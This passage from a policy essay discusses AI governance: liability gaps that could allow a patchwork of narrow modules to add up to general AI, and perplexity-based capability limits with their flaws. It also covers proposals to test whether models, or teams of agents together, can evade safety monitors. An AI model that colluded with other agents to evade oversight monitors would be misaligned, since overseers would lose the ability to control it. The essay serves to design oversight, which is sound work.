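Liability gives people a reason to look for combinations, mostly after something has gone wrong, but it does not detect them. Aguirre's exemptions could encourage a patchwork AGI, because a developer can escape strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. Twenty developers could each honestly show that their module was narrow. If a customer then connected the modules into something general, the customer might be strictly liable as its operator but could be far too poor to pay. If the modules connected to one another through a market, it might be hard to identify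 an operator at all.

His proposed safety tiers have the same gap. They require approval before anyone trains a system that is strong in all three properties, but place no requirements on training a system that is strong in only one. A group of narrow modules could therefore have all three properties even though no module needed approval. Legislators could narrow the gap, and reward separation as well as narrowness, by exempting a module only while its developer prevents it from exchanging unread messages with other systems.

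### Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed people

The leading companies have recently discussed limits of their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman do not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

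OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and at one half it would be 2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea a week earlier. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

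Perplexity scores need adjusting before anyone can compare companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter. If the first model treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that OpenAI employees quickly replied that correcting for this would not be difficult.

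Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises a more fundamental problem. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures, but he points out that pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity after a model's initial training) does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, he compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

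| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica adds that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

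A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure they would, especially if a limit made companies put all their effort into other methods.

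Perplexity is nearly useless for detecting whether models have been combined. Developers measure it on one model, so a thousand copies working together have the same perplexity as one copy. Narrow models would also pass a perplexity limit easily. A model trained only on chemistry would predict novels and contracts badly, so its perplexity on general text would be high even if it were superhuman at chemistry. A limit would therefore give developers some reason to build narrow models, as supporters of separation want, but no reason to keep them apart.

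Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to verify the results. Auditors could give the capability and monitoring tests to teams of agents as well as to single models, but they would first have to know which agents formed a team. Running the monitoring tests on teams would matter if agents could together evade a monitor that none of them could evade alone.

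The estimate of research speed is the most promising for this purpose because it measures a result. If a thousand modest systems together made AI research five times faster, the estimate would rise as much as if one very strong model had done it, even if nobody noticed the systems were working together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a related measure, the share of AI research that AI does, along with measures of how well people oversee agents' actions and how the company divides its computing power. All of these measures cover what happens inside one company. They might not change if agents from many companies combined in an open market and became powerful in finance before they were good at AI research.
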